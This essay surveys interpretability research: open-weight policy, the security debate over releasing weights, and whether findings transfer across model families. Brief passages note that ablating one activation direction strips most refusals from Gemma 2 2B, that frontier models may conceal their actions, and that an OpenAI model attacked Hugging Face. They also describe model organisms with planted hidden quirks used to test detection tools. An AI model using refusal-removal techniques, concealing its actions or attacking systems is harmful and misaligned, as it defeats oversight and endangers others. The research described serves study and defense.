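In mid-2026, the US debate about open weights centred on China. Reuters described Chinese companies as leading in open-weight models. According to Ars Technica, OpenAI and Anthropic had lobbied the US government for help against large-scale distillation or against open-weight models from Chinese labs. The two requests would affect academics differently because limits on distillation would restrict how developers train models, while limits on Chinese models could restrict what a university may download.

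Zuckerberg opposed both in an essay published with Muse Glimmer. In a passage quoted by Fortune (2026), he wrote that restricting access to foreign open models would not be effective, and that the United States should remove the hurdles facing its own open models. He also defended distillation on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe", according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026). Meta would benefit from these policies because it publishes open models and uses distillation to make them.

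The Trump administration promised to crack down on Chinese companies that distil American models. On 8 September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese developers, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, of doing so on an industrial scale. The accusation doesn't forbid anyone to use their models, but it could make a university's lawyers or funders nervous about a project built on Alibaba's Qwen.

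In October the US government went further and barred federal agencies from using DeepSeek, according to a report that the news site carrying Kitson's article published the same day. The rule doesn't by itself bind the universities that agencies fund, and the publicly known measures do not amount to a general ban on Chinese models in academic research. But government laboratories work with universities, and a shared project might have to follow the stricter partner's rules.

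How much sense a restriction makes for interpretability research depends on the reason for it. A government may worry that users of a Chinese chatbot send sensitive data to servers in China. That concern doesn't apply to a researcher who runs downloaded Qwen weights on a university machine, because this sends nothing to Alibaba. If officials worry instead about hidden faults in the model, a ban would also stop the academics best placed to look for them. A rule based only on who developed the model would restrict research in both cases.

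A successful crackdown on distillation could also reduce the supply of open models. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, argues that if the accusations are true, open models partly depend on training that closed labs paid for. Cutting off that source could make future Chinese models weaker or more expensive, and their developers might publish fewer of them. Artzi notes that observers disagree about how much distillation took place and how well it works.

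European law gives developers a small incentive to publish weights. Under Article 53 of the EU's AI Act, developers of open-source models owe regulators and other companies less technical documentation. The Next Web explains that the exemption requires public weights and a license without non-commercial clauses or user thresholds. Muse Glimmer's license seems to meet these conditions, but Muse Spark Open's probably doesn't because it includes a revenue limit. The exemption also doesn't apply to models that regulators classify as posing systemic risk, so the law does little to encourage the release of the largest models, though it doesn't forbid it.

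### The security case and the academic reply

The strongest security argument against releasing weights is that a company cannot restrict or fix the copies people have downloaded. With a hosted model, it can add filters, block users who misuse the model and correct a fault for everyone. If a released model gives useful help with biological weapons, as Wang's remarks suggest Meta feared, the company cannot recall it after discovering the danger.

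Safety training reduces the risk, but someone with the weights can undo much of it. Interpretability research has shown ways to do this. For example, Galichin and colleagues stopped most of Gemma 2 2B's refusals by removing one direction from its activations. Meta nevertheless says its extra training was enough for Muse Spark Open to meet the thresholds in its safety framework, which covers the most severe risks. That judgement is only convincing if Meta's evaluators tried as hard to remove the safeguards as a malicious user would.

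Artzi, a professor at Cornell who also works for Google DeepMind, accepts that the security concerns are legitimate. Safeguards on closed models can fail, but Artzi compares releasing a model openly to leaving a pistol on the table, and keeping it closed to locking the pistol in a cabinet. It may also be easier to regulate a few large companies than thousands of people running their own copies. When a closed model causes damage, the victim has a company to hold responsible.

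Artzi's example is an OpenAI model's attack on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Hugging Face could turn to OpenAI afterwards, which shows the advantage of closed models in accountability. But supporters of open weights can cite the same incident. According to Reuters, Hugging Face said it had defended itself with a Chinese open-weight model because closed models restrict cybersecurity work.

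Academics mainly reply that they can't do much of their research without open models. Artzi calls them "a lifeline for academic research", including Artzi's own, and expects that having many different models would make power less concentrated and encourage new ideas about how to build them. In the essay quoted by ABC News, Zuckerberg also warns against leaving advanced AI in the hands of a few companies, governments or other institutions.

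The research argument for open releases is also a safety argument, because outsiders who can inspect a model may find a fault that its developer missed or preferred not to report. Meta says that open releases help safety work advance across the field. This benefit is harder to measure than the risk, because studies improve monitoring methods gradually, while a single misuse of a released model could cause a disaster.

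Academics' and developers' interests conflict less over small models. A 2-billion-parameter model gives a malicious user little that stronger models don't already offer, and academics do much of their interpretability work on models of about that size. A policy that kept only the most dangerous models closed would not affect most of this research. Their interests do conflict over frontier models, which can carry out cyberattacks and may conceal what they are doing. Academics have good reasons to study these behaviours in the models that show them most clearly, but those are also the models that developers have good reasons not to release to everyone.

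A developer could also provide access without publishing weights, by keeping a model on its own servers and letting approved researchers record and change its activations. This would address much of the security concern, but the researchers could lose access, as Codex users did.

### How likely is a lasting stop?

The leading open models have come from a different place every few years. Alderson recalls that Llama was the best-known series before Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax overtook it. By August 2026 Kimi K3 was among the leaders. In October Lambert called Muse Spark Open the strongest American open model by a wide margin, though still behind Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI.

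New suppliers were also arriving. Lambert mentions Beam, the first model from the American company Reflection, and a large new model from the French company Mistral, though the Mistral model's weights were not yet available. Lambert counts more than 20 Chinese open models that would have been better than the best Western one if Meta's and Reflection's models were excluded. If one company stopped releasing models, academics would therefore still have many others to choose from, but they would lose the SAEs, tutorials and code made for that company's models.

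Having many suppliers protects research less if they all depend on the same conditions. *Open Weight Durability* lists four such conditions: heavy investment in AI, OpenAI and Anthropic's lead over everyone else, the prestige of open releases, and light regulation. It argues that open models don't pay for themselves, so a company that publishes weights today might stop if any of these conditions changed.

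An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose there are five suppliers and each has a 30% chance of stopping in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that all five stop is

    0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 ≈ 0.2%

Now suppose there is also a 10% chance of a shock, such as a collapse in investment, that raises each supplier's chance of stopping to 80%. The total becomes

    (0.1 × 0.8⁵) + (0.9 × 0.3⁵) ≈ 3.5%

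The shock makes a complete stop in releases about 14 times as likely, but still improbable. A national law against open weights would be a smaller shock, because developers in other countries could keep releasing them.

The post also predicts that companies open their models when they are behind and close them when they are ahead. Meta's record fits this fairly well. It published Llama while OpenAI led, and it kept Muse Wonder closed once it had a model that Lambert ranks close to the best from OpenAI and Google. But it also released Muse Spark Open three days after Muse Wonder, so catching up did not end its open releases. Moonshot and Alibaba published models that Reuters describes as rivaling the top American systems. Neither company has clearly taken the lead, so their releases do not really test whether companies close their models when they are ahead.

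Funding is the most serious long-term problem. Artzi points out that volunteers can write open-source software with little more than their time, while training a large model requires expensive hardware and energy. Chinese state support may cover part of the cost, but outsiders can't tell how much, or how long it will last. *Open Weight Durability* considers chip companies a more durable source of funding, because a company like Nvidia sells more processors when more people run their own models. Such a company would have a reason to keep publishing weights even if it had the best model.

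Meta also has strategic reasons to continue releasing open models. According to Kitson, Wang expects open models to dominate the industry, wants the United States to remain the centre of their development, and would welcome their use by developers in China. Those reasons support releasing good models, but not necessarily the best ones.

A complete and lasting stop to open model releases seems unlikely over the next few years. A lasting gap between the strongest closed models and the open ones is much more likely, and Meta has already made it company policy. Small models are the most likely to keep being released, since they cost less to train and raise fewer security concerns. Researchers who need the largest open models are at greater risk of losing access, because a few companies supply most of them and could decide that their second-best models have also become too valuable or too dangerous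 to publish.

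## Do findings from a few model families hold for other models?

A researcher who finds a mechanism in Gemma 2 2B usually hopes to have learned something about language models in general. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) argues that the field has no clear principles for generalizing from one model to others. Generalizing from a sample to a larger population works only if the sample is representative. The available models are not representative of possible models, because developers built most of them for commercial reasons or particular research projects. Interpretability researchers narrow the sample further by concentrating on a few model families. Cognitive scientists have a similar problem, since they have relied heavily on English speakers from Western, industrialized countries.

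Trott considers two objections. The first is that some researchers may only want to understand one important model, so they don't need their findings to generalize. Trott replies that most of the field does aim for general claims. The second is that if software could find the circuits in any new model automatically, nobody would have to extrapolate from older ones. Trott replies that researchers would still need a way to describe how two models are alike.

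### Five ways for two models to correspond

Two models can share a mechanism in some respects and differ in others. Trott distinguishes five kinds of correspondence, using induction heads as an example. Each attention block contains several heads, and each head has its own pattern of attention to earlier tokens. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. If a text has already mentioned "Marie Curie", the head makes the model more likely to continue a later "Marie" with "Curie".

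| Correspondence | What it compares | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Whether a component in each model does the same job | Present in models of various sizes |
| Developmental | Whether the component appears at a similar point in training | Similar development across models |
| Positional | Whether it is in the same layer, or equally far through the model | Usually at similar relative depths |
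| Relational | Whether it connects to other components in the same way | Always paired with a head that attends to the previous token |
| Configurational | Whether it matches a particular region or shape in the weights or activations | Not among the matches listed |

Only the functional match is necessary for saying that two models have the same mechanism, but the other matches make the claim more convincing. An attention head's number within its layer is arbitrary, because the heads in a layer work in parallel and any of them could learn any function during training.

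Trott then tested two of these correspondences, developmental and positional, on a very simple component: a head that attends to the token immediately before the current one. The score for a head on a sentence of n tokens is the average share of attention that goes to the previous token:

    score = [A(2→1) + A(3→2) + … + A(n→n−1)] / (n − 1)

If the shares in a four-token sentence are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the score is 0.8.

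The experiment covered four sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. EleutherAI has released nine versions of each size, trained with different random seeds, which makes 36 models. Trott used ten English stories to measure each model at 16 points in its training, and ran the experiment on a laptop.

In all four sizes of Pythia, strong attention to the previous token appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion of the 300 billion training tokens. A single curve based only on the training step explained 95% of the variation in the models' highest scores. Larger models developed the behaviour slightly earlier and more quickly, and reached a higher peak.

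The position of these heads varied much more. In the smallest model, they tended to form in layer 3 or 4, depending on the seed. Across sizes, they tended somewhat towards the middle layers, but with little consistency.

The experiment is an easy test of generalization because all the models share a design and training data. It also recorded only where the attention heads attend, without switching any off to see whether the model's predictions depend on them. Researchers can't repeat it on Gemma or Qwen because Google and Alibaba haven't released comparable sets of seeds and checkpoints.

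### Steering methods that failed on other models

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) retested three steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The original studies had used only a few models.

One of the methods, DoLa, is meant to make answers more factual. It compares the next-token probabilities at the model's last layer with those at an earlier layer, and favours tokens whose probability has risen most. This assumes that factual knowledge builds up gradually through the layers. The DoLa paper had reported results only for the first generation of Llama.

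On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, DoLa raised the accuracy of Llama 1 7B from 26% to 32% on the simplest measure. Pythia 6.9B gained three points. Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 7B gained nothing, and Qwen 2 72B fell from 44% to 39%. Da Silva and colleagues found that correct and incorrect answers both had low probabilities until the same layer, where both rose sharply, so an earlier layer offered little useful contrast.

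The other two methods are meant to compress worked examples into a single vector. Given several countries paired with their capitals, a model can usually supply the capital of the next country. A function vector sums the average outputs of selected attention heads on prompts of this kind, while a task vector is a copy of the residual stream at one layer. Inserting either vector into the model's activations on a prompt without examples should make the model do the task.

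Da Silva and colleagues tried 11 such tasks and compared the results with each model's accuracy when given five examples. The table gives the share of model-task combinations that recovered at least half, or at least 90%, of that accuracy.

| Method | At least half | At least 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 20% |
| Function vector, best settings for each model and task | 76% | 52% |
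| Task vector, best layer | 69% | 35% |

Much of the failure came from settings that had suited the first models. The claim that a few heads encode the task described GPT-J fairly well, but not one version of Mistral 7B. In GPT-J, which was studied in the original work on function vectors, using more than about ten heads made little difference. In the Mistral model, the vector for capitals had no real effect until it included 128 heads, about 10% of the total, and it kept improving up to 512.

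The team compared the models' layers, heads, vocabularies and other design features, but found no pattern that explained the differences. Gemma 2 9B behaved very differently from the rest. Its top prediction already had a probability close to 100% in early layers, perhaps because Google trained the model by distillation. This is a reason to be cautious about Gemma 2, which has some of the best public interpretability tools.

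Some of this variation comes from the prompt rather than the model. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence that, even within a single model, the same steering vector can help on one prompt and do nothing or have the opposite effect on another. Someone who tests one new model on one small dataset can't easily tell whether the model or the prompts caused a failure.

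### A warning from research on training

Many teams researching how to train models to reason tested their methods mainly on Qwen. The usual method is reinforcement learning with a checker. The model attempts a maths problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the correct attempts more likely.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models with random rewards instead of rewarding correct answers. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a standard set of math problems, still rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when correct answers were rewarded. Random rewards often did not improve Llama 3 or OLMo 2. A team that tested a new kind of reward only on Qwen could therefore have credited it with a gain that random rewards would mostly have produced too.

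Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to a bias in the training algorithm that strengthens behaviors the model already has. Qwen often writes its solutions as code, without running it, and solutions written this way tend to be better. Their share rose from 65% to over 90% under these rewards.

Others suspect that the test problems were in Qwen's training data. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, reports that when researchers gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reconstructed 54.6% of the problems, while Llama 3.1 8B reconstructed 3.8%. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the random-reward experiment and found little benefit for Llama. Random rewards also did little for the instruction-tuned version of the same Qwen model, so being a Qwen model was not enough to produce a large gain.

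A later experiment suggests that the stage of training matters too. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave random rewards to versions of OLMo 2 7B from different stages of its training. The rewards had little effect on versions from pretraining, but some runs improved greatly once the model had entered mid-training, a later stage with more carefully selected data. In one comparison, a mid-training version and an earlier one learned from identical answers with identical random rewards. The mid-training version went from 13.5% to 80% in its best run, while the earlier version never finished above 14%.

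Average gains were much smaller, at most 13.7 points for the mid-training version. But the team used newly generated problems, so memorized test questions can't be the full explanation. The apparent difference between Qwen and OLMo may partly have been a difference between stages of training. Outsiders can investigate this with OLMo's public checkpoints.

### Comparisons of tools that depend on the model

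Which interpretability tool performs better can also depend on the model. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda found that transcoders did well against SAEs on GPT-2 small. Google found the reverse on Gemma 2 2B. Replacing a feed-forward block's output with a transcoder's approximation harmed the model's predictions more than using an approximation from an SAE with the same L0.

Google suggested that transcoders might suit larger models or newer feed-forward designs less well, that its JumpReLU method might help SAEs more than transcoders, or that one of the teams might have made an error in its code. The two experiments differed in both the language model and the training method, so the reversal can't be clearly attributed to Gemma itself. It does show that the GPT-2 result could not be relied on to predict which tool would do better on Gemma.

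In other cases, a difference between families comes from the tool. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) connected three language models to three image encoders, which convert pictures into vectors that a language model can process. It measured how many of these vectors different tools could match to a word that described the picture. EmbeddingLens, a common tool, compares the vectors with the model's input vectors for single tokens. It found matches for 34–62% of the vectors in models built on OLMo, 20–50% in those built on Llama 3 and under 20% in those built on Qwen2.

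A researcher who relied on EmbeddingLens might conclude that Qwen2 represents images in a way that has little to do with words. The team's own tool, LatentLens, instead compares the image vectors with the vectors the language model computes for words in real sentences. With LatentLens, most image vectors had a suitable match in every model.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) studied whether the standard way of testing such tools generalizes. A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately given a hidden behaviour to check whether a tool finds it. The team made 61 from OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, each with one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military conversations.

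The team used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, and then looked for the quirks with four tools, including the Jacobian lens. How well a tool worked depended strongly on the training method, and the ranking of training methods usually changed from one quirk or base model to another. For example, OLMo and Gemma produced similar rankings for the Italian food quirk but not for the cake quirk. Shuffling the order of the training data changed the results much less, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

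Two of the tools had great difficulty finding the quirk in both base models when the team added it during a normal stage of the model's later training instead of afterwards. Distillation also made detection harder. The team trained 96 more models on the organisms' answers, each starting from the base model that its organism had not used. An activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, identified the quirk 16.3% of the time in these models, compared with 41.1% in the directly trained ones.

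A benchmark could make a tool look much better or worse than it is if all its model organisms come from one base model and one training method. Both base models in this study are small and the quirks are harmless, so the results may differ for larger models with dangerous behaviours.

### Carrying a direction from one model to another

In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that some findings carry over to other models. They took a direction found in one model, translated it into another model's activations and tested whether it still worked. They used 11 instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Phi and Mistral families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, which form 110 ordered pairs.

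A direction can't simply be copied, because the residual streams of two models can differ in length and their entries don't correspond. The researchers therefore ran both models on the same prompts and recorded a vector x from the source model and a vector y from the target model for each prompt. They then fitted a linear map from one to the other:

    y ≈ xA + b

Here A is a matrix and b is a constant offset. Ridge regression fits them by minimizing the squared error plus a penalty λ on large entries in A. The prompts don't need labels. The directions in this study are differences between two averages, so b cancels out, and a source direction δ becomes δA in the target.

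One example is a direction for correctness. The team showed the source model 50 multiple-choice questions, each followed by every possible answer in turn. The direction is the average vector for correct answers minus the average for wrong ones. After carrying it to the target, the team used it to choose answers, picking the one whose vector pointed furthest in that direction. The measure of success is

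    recovery = (carried − none) / (own − none)

where the three terms are the target's accuracy with the carried direction, with no direction, and with a direction built from the target's own activations. Llama 3.1 8B scores 34% on TruthfulQA with no direction and 78% with its own. A carried direction that reached 67% would recover (67 − 34) / (78 − 34) = 75% of the improvement.

Another example is a sentiment probe, which separates positive from negative reviews. The targets' own probes were right 89.5% of the time on average, and guessing would give 50%. For both tools, the result depended on the prompts used to fit the map:

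| Prompts used to fit the map | Correctness recovery, ARC (science questions) | Correctness recovery, TruthfulQA | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,400 ordinary questions | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| The same, plus unlabelled examples of the task | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| School maths problems only | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |

A negative recovery means the transferred direction did worse than using no direction. The random directions the team used as a control did no better than chance.

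The failures occur because ridge regression can learn to translate a direction only if the prompts vary along it. If the prompts' total variation along a direction is v, the map keeps roughly v / (v + λ) of that direction, where λ is the ridge penalty. With λ = 1, it keeps 99% when v is 99, but only 20% when v is 0.25. Maths problems differ very little in sentiment, so a map fitted to them keeps almost none of the sentiment direction.

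This also explains the weak ARC result in the first row. The ordinary questions included 600 from ARC without their possible answers, whereas the correctness direction depends on vectors for a question followed by an answer.

Armstrong and colleagues turned this into a score for how well the prompts cover a direction, which researchers can calculate without labels for the target. They also transferred a refusal direction between models, and runs with a score of at least 0.95 recovered 99% on average, while those below 0.8 recovered 4%. With suitable prompts, the refusal direction transferred equally well within and between model families, and model size mattered little.

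The team tested only linear directions, not SAE latents or circuits. Fitting the map also requires the target model's activations, so the method can't transfer a finding from Gemma to a closed model.

### One dictionary for four models

In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) asked whether several models could share SAE latents. They trained a single dictionary for four base models with about 1 billion parameters each, from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 series. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but a given latent is meant to represent the same concept in all four.

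The shared SAE captured 96.6% as much variation in activations as separate SAEs did. The correlation between a shared latent's activity in two models was 1.8 times that between the best-matching latents from separate SAEs. A single description per shared latent worked about as well as descriptions written for separate SAEs, although the team compared only latents with clear descriptions.

The high correlations are partly a product of the training method, which often selected the active latents for all four models together and rewarded latents that helped reconstruct the other models' activations. The descriptions are better evidence, because nothing in the training directly rewarded latents for having the same meaning.

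Earlier work, such as *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), instead compared separately trained SAEs. According to Ognev and colleagues, that approach matches only a minority of latents. A low match rate is weak evidence that two models use different concepts, because even two SAEs for the same model can differ in most of their latents. The shared dictionary shows that four small models can be described in the same terms, but not that their computations are the same.

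### Can an open model explain a closed one?

Many people most want to understand closed models such as Claude and GPT. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) conclude in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that closed models can't support claims about mechanisms, and that open weights are only sometimes enough, because some questions also require the training data or code. An outsider who wants to explain GPT-4o has to study an open model, called a surrogate, in its place.

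*Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, compared 11 models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families to test how far findings from some models can be trusted to hold for others. The study had to leave out Claude and GPT-5 because their developers don't give users the probabilities of the models' answers.

Their main test used BoolQ, a set of true-or-false questions about short passages. For each question, they calculated how strongly a model favoured "true". They then deleted one sentence at a time to see how much the answer depended on it:

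    log-odds = log P(true) − log P(false)
    importance of a sentence = log-odds with it − log-odds without it

Suppose a model gives "true" a probability of 90% and "false" 10%, so the log-odds are about 2.2. If deleting a sentence changes this to 60% and 40%, the log-odds fall to 0.4, and the sentence's importance is the drop of 1.8. Another model could start at 90% but depend on a different sentence.

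The team measured agreement with r², which ranges from 0 (no linear relationship between two models' values) to 1 (a perfect one). The median across pairs of models was 0.72 for the log-odds and 0.45 for the importance of sentences. When the team deleted single words, agreement on importance fell to 0.17.

The open models' attention patterns agreed much better, with a median of 0.90, but they poorly predicted what influenced the answers. Attention in one model explained about 0.2% of the variation in importance in another. A researcher who saw two models attend to the same words could easily overestimate how similar the models are.

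Chlenski and colleagues write in summary that models which agree on the answer often disagree on the reason, but their more detailed numbers suggest a milder conclusion. Much of the agreement on confidence (log-odds) arises because most models can tell true statements from false ones. Among questions whose correct answer is "true", agreement was 0.50 for confidence and 0.43 for reasons (importance). Among those whose correct answer is "false", it was 0.41 and 0.43. Within each group, the models agreed about their reasons roughly as well as about their confidence, and only moderately on both.

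How well a surrogate works also depends on the question. The team used Qwen 2.5 14B to predict which sentence in the passage mattered most to GPT-4o. On the third of questions where one sentence supported the answer most strongly, Qwen picked the right sentence 82% of the time, compared with 29% for chance and 63% for choosing the sentence that shared the most words with the question. On the other two-thirds, Qwen was right 47% of the time. Qwen's confidence in its own answer did not help identify the questions on which it was a good surrogate.

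These tests show which parts of the text an answer depends on, but not how the model computes the answer. Two models could rely on the same sentence but process it through different circuits, so a claim about mechanisms requires other evidence as well as a good result on these tests. A result can also no longer hold after a company updates its model. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of prime number recognition on which GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's scores changed by up to 60% between March and June 2023.

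### Which kinds of findings carry over

The two studies of steering counted different models, which may explain why their results seem to contradict each other. Armstrong and colleagues found that directions carried over in almost every pair of models, but they included a target model only if its own direction worked. For instance, they dropped Mistral 7B as a target for refusal because it refused only 9% of harmful requests before steering. They also chose the strength of the refusal steering separately for each target and had to use a later layer for Qwen2.5-72B. Da Silva and colleagues included the models on which a method failed, and there were many. Together, the results suggest that a direction can usually be translated between two models that each have a usable one, but a researcher has to test whether the new model does and adjust the settings.

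| Kind of finding | Does it hold in other models? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A simple mechanism exists | Usually | Trott |
| It forms at a certain point in training | Yes within Pythia, but few other families allow the test | Trott |
| A concept corresponds to a direction | Usually, if the map's prompts cover it | Armstrong and colleagues |
| An SAE latent has a counterpart | Yes for four small models that share a dictionary | Ognev and colleagues |
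| An answer depends on a particular sentence | Sometimes | Chlenski and colleagues |
| A mechanism occupies a certain layer or number of heads | Often not | Trott; Da Silva and colleagues |
| A method improves results by a certain amount | Often not | Da Silva and colleagues; Shao and colleagues |
| One method is better than another | Often not | Szablewski and colleagues |

This pattern makes sense because all of these models learn to predict text, and keeping track of the previous token or the sentiment of a review helps any of them do that. The task doesn't determine which layer keeps track of these things. Effect sizes and rankings depend on even more details, including the training data, the stage of training and the settings of the tool.

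Even the positive results come from a limited set of models. The 110 pairs in the study of linear maps involve only 11 models, and Armstrong and colleagues found that accounting for this made their margins of error two to three times wider. The five families are also all transformers trained largely on text from the internet. A mechanism they share could exist in all good language models, or it could reflect choices their developers happened to have in common.

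Rankings of methods call for the most caution, and some of the best-known evidence against SAEs comes from rankings on a single model family. AxBench, *Pando* and Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests all used Gemma 2. Their conclusions may well hold for other models, since the simpler methods often outperformed SAEs by a wide margin. Researchers could now check this by repeating AxBench on a Qwen model with the SAEs from Qwen-Scope.

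## Can academics reduce their dependence on developers?

Academics can already rely less on developers' tools, and sometimes on their models. Researchers outside the companies train their own sparse autoencoders, non-profits and universities publish complete models, and public money pays for shared hardware. These options don't give academics access to the internals of closed models such as Claude.

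### Training SAEs outside the companies

Outside groups have published SAEs for company models since 2024. Fudan University's Llama Scope has 256 SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, covering every layer, with about 32,000 or 128,000 latents each. EleutherAI has published SAEs for Llama 3 8B. Training SAEs for larger models is harder because the SAEs are larger too.

Alibaba's SAEs for Qwen3.5-27B have 81,920 latents in each layer, and the model's residual stream has 5,120 entries. Leaving out small terms, the figures in *Qwen-Scope* give

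    2 × 81,920 × 5,120 ≈ 0.84 billion parameters per layer
    0.84 billion × 64 layers ≈ 54 billion parameters

The factor of 2 is there because an SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The set has twice as many parameters as the language model. Alibaba released two such sets, one for each L0 value.

*Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* is an unofficial set of SAEs for a newer model of the same size. It also covers all 64 layers, but each SAE has half as many latents, reducing the total to about 27 billion parameters. Each SAE was trained on 110 million tokens of text.

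Many universities could afford the computation for a set like this. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per parameter for each token, and running a finished model takes two:

    SAEs:            6 × 27 billion × 110 million ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁹
    language model:  2 × 27 billion × 110 million ≈ 0.6 × 10¹⁹

An H100 that sustains 400 trillion calculations a second would finish in about 17 hours. Training SAEs as wide as Alibaba's on 8 billion tokens would take about 2,100 hours on one H100, or 11 days on eight. These figures are minimums because they exclude failed runs and the work of choosing settings.

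Memory and storage are bigger problems. Training usually needs about 16 bytes per parameter, so training SAEs as wide as Alibaba's for all 64 layers at once would fill 11 H100s before loading the language model. A group could train SAEs for a few layers at a time, but it would then have to rerun the language model for each batch of layers or save the activations, which would take about 5 petabytes for 8 billion tokens.

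The short training run also limits how well the unofficial SAEs reconstruct the activations. Depending on the layer, they miss between 6% and 23% of the variation. Their developer trained them only on code, for use in a method of speeding up code generation in which a small "draft" model proposes tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them. Blocking the 1,000 latents most specific to code lowered the acceptance rate by 18.3%, while blocking random latents had almost no effect, so the code-specific latents carry information that matters for code.

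The SAEs were trained on code and are less suitable for other text. The developer also published an earlier version of each SAE, saved after 50 million tokens, for reference. More training on code made the SAEs worse on the reasoning that Qwen writes before an answer. On that text, the earlier version lost 8.5% on the developer's quality measure and the final version lost 16%.

Control over the training text is also the main attraction of training one's own SAEs. HuggingAnalist's *Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct Sparse Autoencoders* covers only four layers of a small model, but its training mixture combines maths reasoning, safety conversations, jailbreak prompts and educational web pages. Concepts related to refusal should be more common in that mixture than in Alibaba's pretraining data. All the named datasets are public, so another group could repeat the training with a new seed, which nobody outside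 Alibaba can do for Qwen-Scope.

Outsiders can also produce SAEs for a new model before its developer does. The unofficial set works on Qwen3.8, while Alibaba's suite only goes up to Qwen3.5. But somebody has to train new SAEs for each new model, and outsiders could not have trained any for Qwen3.8 if Alibaba had not published the weights.

### Fully open models

James Landay, who directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), thinks open weights aren't enough for science. In Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026), Landay calls them "open distribution". For example, someone who has only the weights can't study how the training data shaped a model's cultural assumptions, and can only guess why the model behaves as it does.

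Fully open models have allowed several studies of this kind. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) cites one by researchers at Northeastern and Johns Hopkins, who tested whether an Olmo model's stated knowledge cutoff matches the information it relies on. They could compare its answers with the training data. A team from the University of Texas at Austin, Northeastern and the MD Anderson Cancer Center used infini-gram, a search engine for very large text collections, to study how Olmo 3 reasons about drug names. Ai2 picked these examples to promote its approach, but outsiders could not do the same work on Gemma or Qwen.

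Pythia has been the standard choice for studying how mechanisms develop. Trott cites earlier research in which several specialized circuits began to form after a model had read 2 to 10 billion tokens. Researchers can see this only if the developer saved copies of the model during training. Trott's own comparison also needed Pythia's repeated seeds to separate the variation between seeds from the variation between model sizes. Models of the same size with different seeds developed more alike than models of different sizes did.

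But Pythia dates from 2023 and was never a strong model. According to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, Pythia's largest version scores at about chance level on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and can process only 2,048 tokens at once. Ai2 released a successor, Olmicro, on 30 November 2026. It consists of five base models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, along with their training data, code and 1,707 checkpoints. Ai2 also included training logs and shorter experiments with the design.

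The smallest model takes about a day to pretrain on one machine with eight of Nvidia's B300 processors. A university with such a machine could train nine copies from different seeds in about nine days, without needing a developer to supply them. The largest takes a week on 16 of these machines, or about 21,500 processor-hours. Designing a new model takes much more computing time than the final run. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) estimates that exploratory work sometimes takes up 82% of a training effort. At that rate, a project with a final run of 21,500 processor-hours would take about 119,000 in total.

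Olmicro is hard to compare with ordinary transformers because only 20% of its layers use full attention. The rest are recurrent and carry forward a running summary of the text instead of accessing each earlier token directly. Researchers can't inspect those layers for induction heads or other attention patterns, and circuit-tracing software written for attention will need changes. A mechanism found in Olmicro may therefore look different in Gemma 3 or not exist there.

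For larger models, academics can use Olmo 3, released in November 2025, or Olmo 3.1, released that December. Ai2's *Olmo 3* describes releasing the whole "model flow", every stage from the training data to the finished model. The Swiss AI Initiative, led by two public universities, offers Apertus, which has a version with 70 billion parameters. Apertus 70B, Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3.1 32B share the top score in Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index*, 89 out of 100. The European Open Source AI Index also lists YuLan-Mini, from the Gaoling School of Artificial Intelligence in Beijing. Academics who need a fully open model therefore have more than one supplier, but far fewer models to choose from than people who need only weights.

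### How far fully open models trail

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. Fully open models are further behind, with Olmo well short of the best open-weight models.

Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo's later training stages, writes in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2* that the Olmo models are far from the frontier even among models of similar size. Lambert also thinks that the public recipes for post-training, which turns a base model into a useful assistant, are about as far behind as they have ever been, and that the gap is growing.

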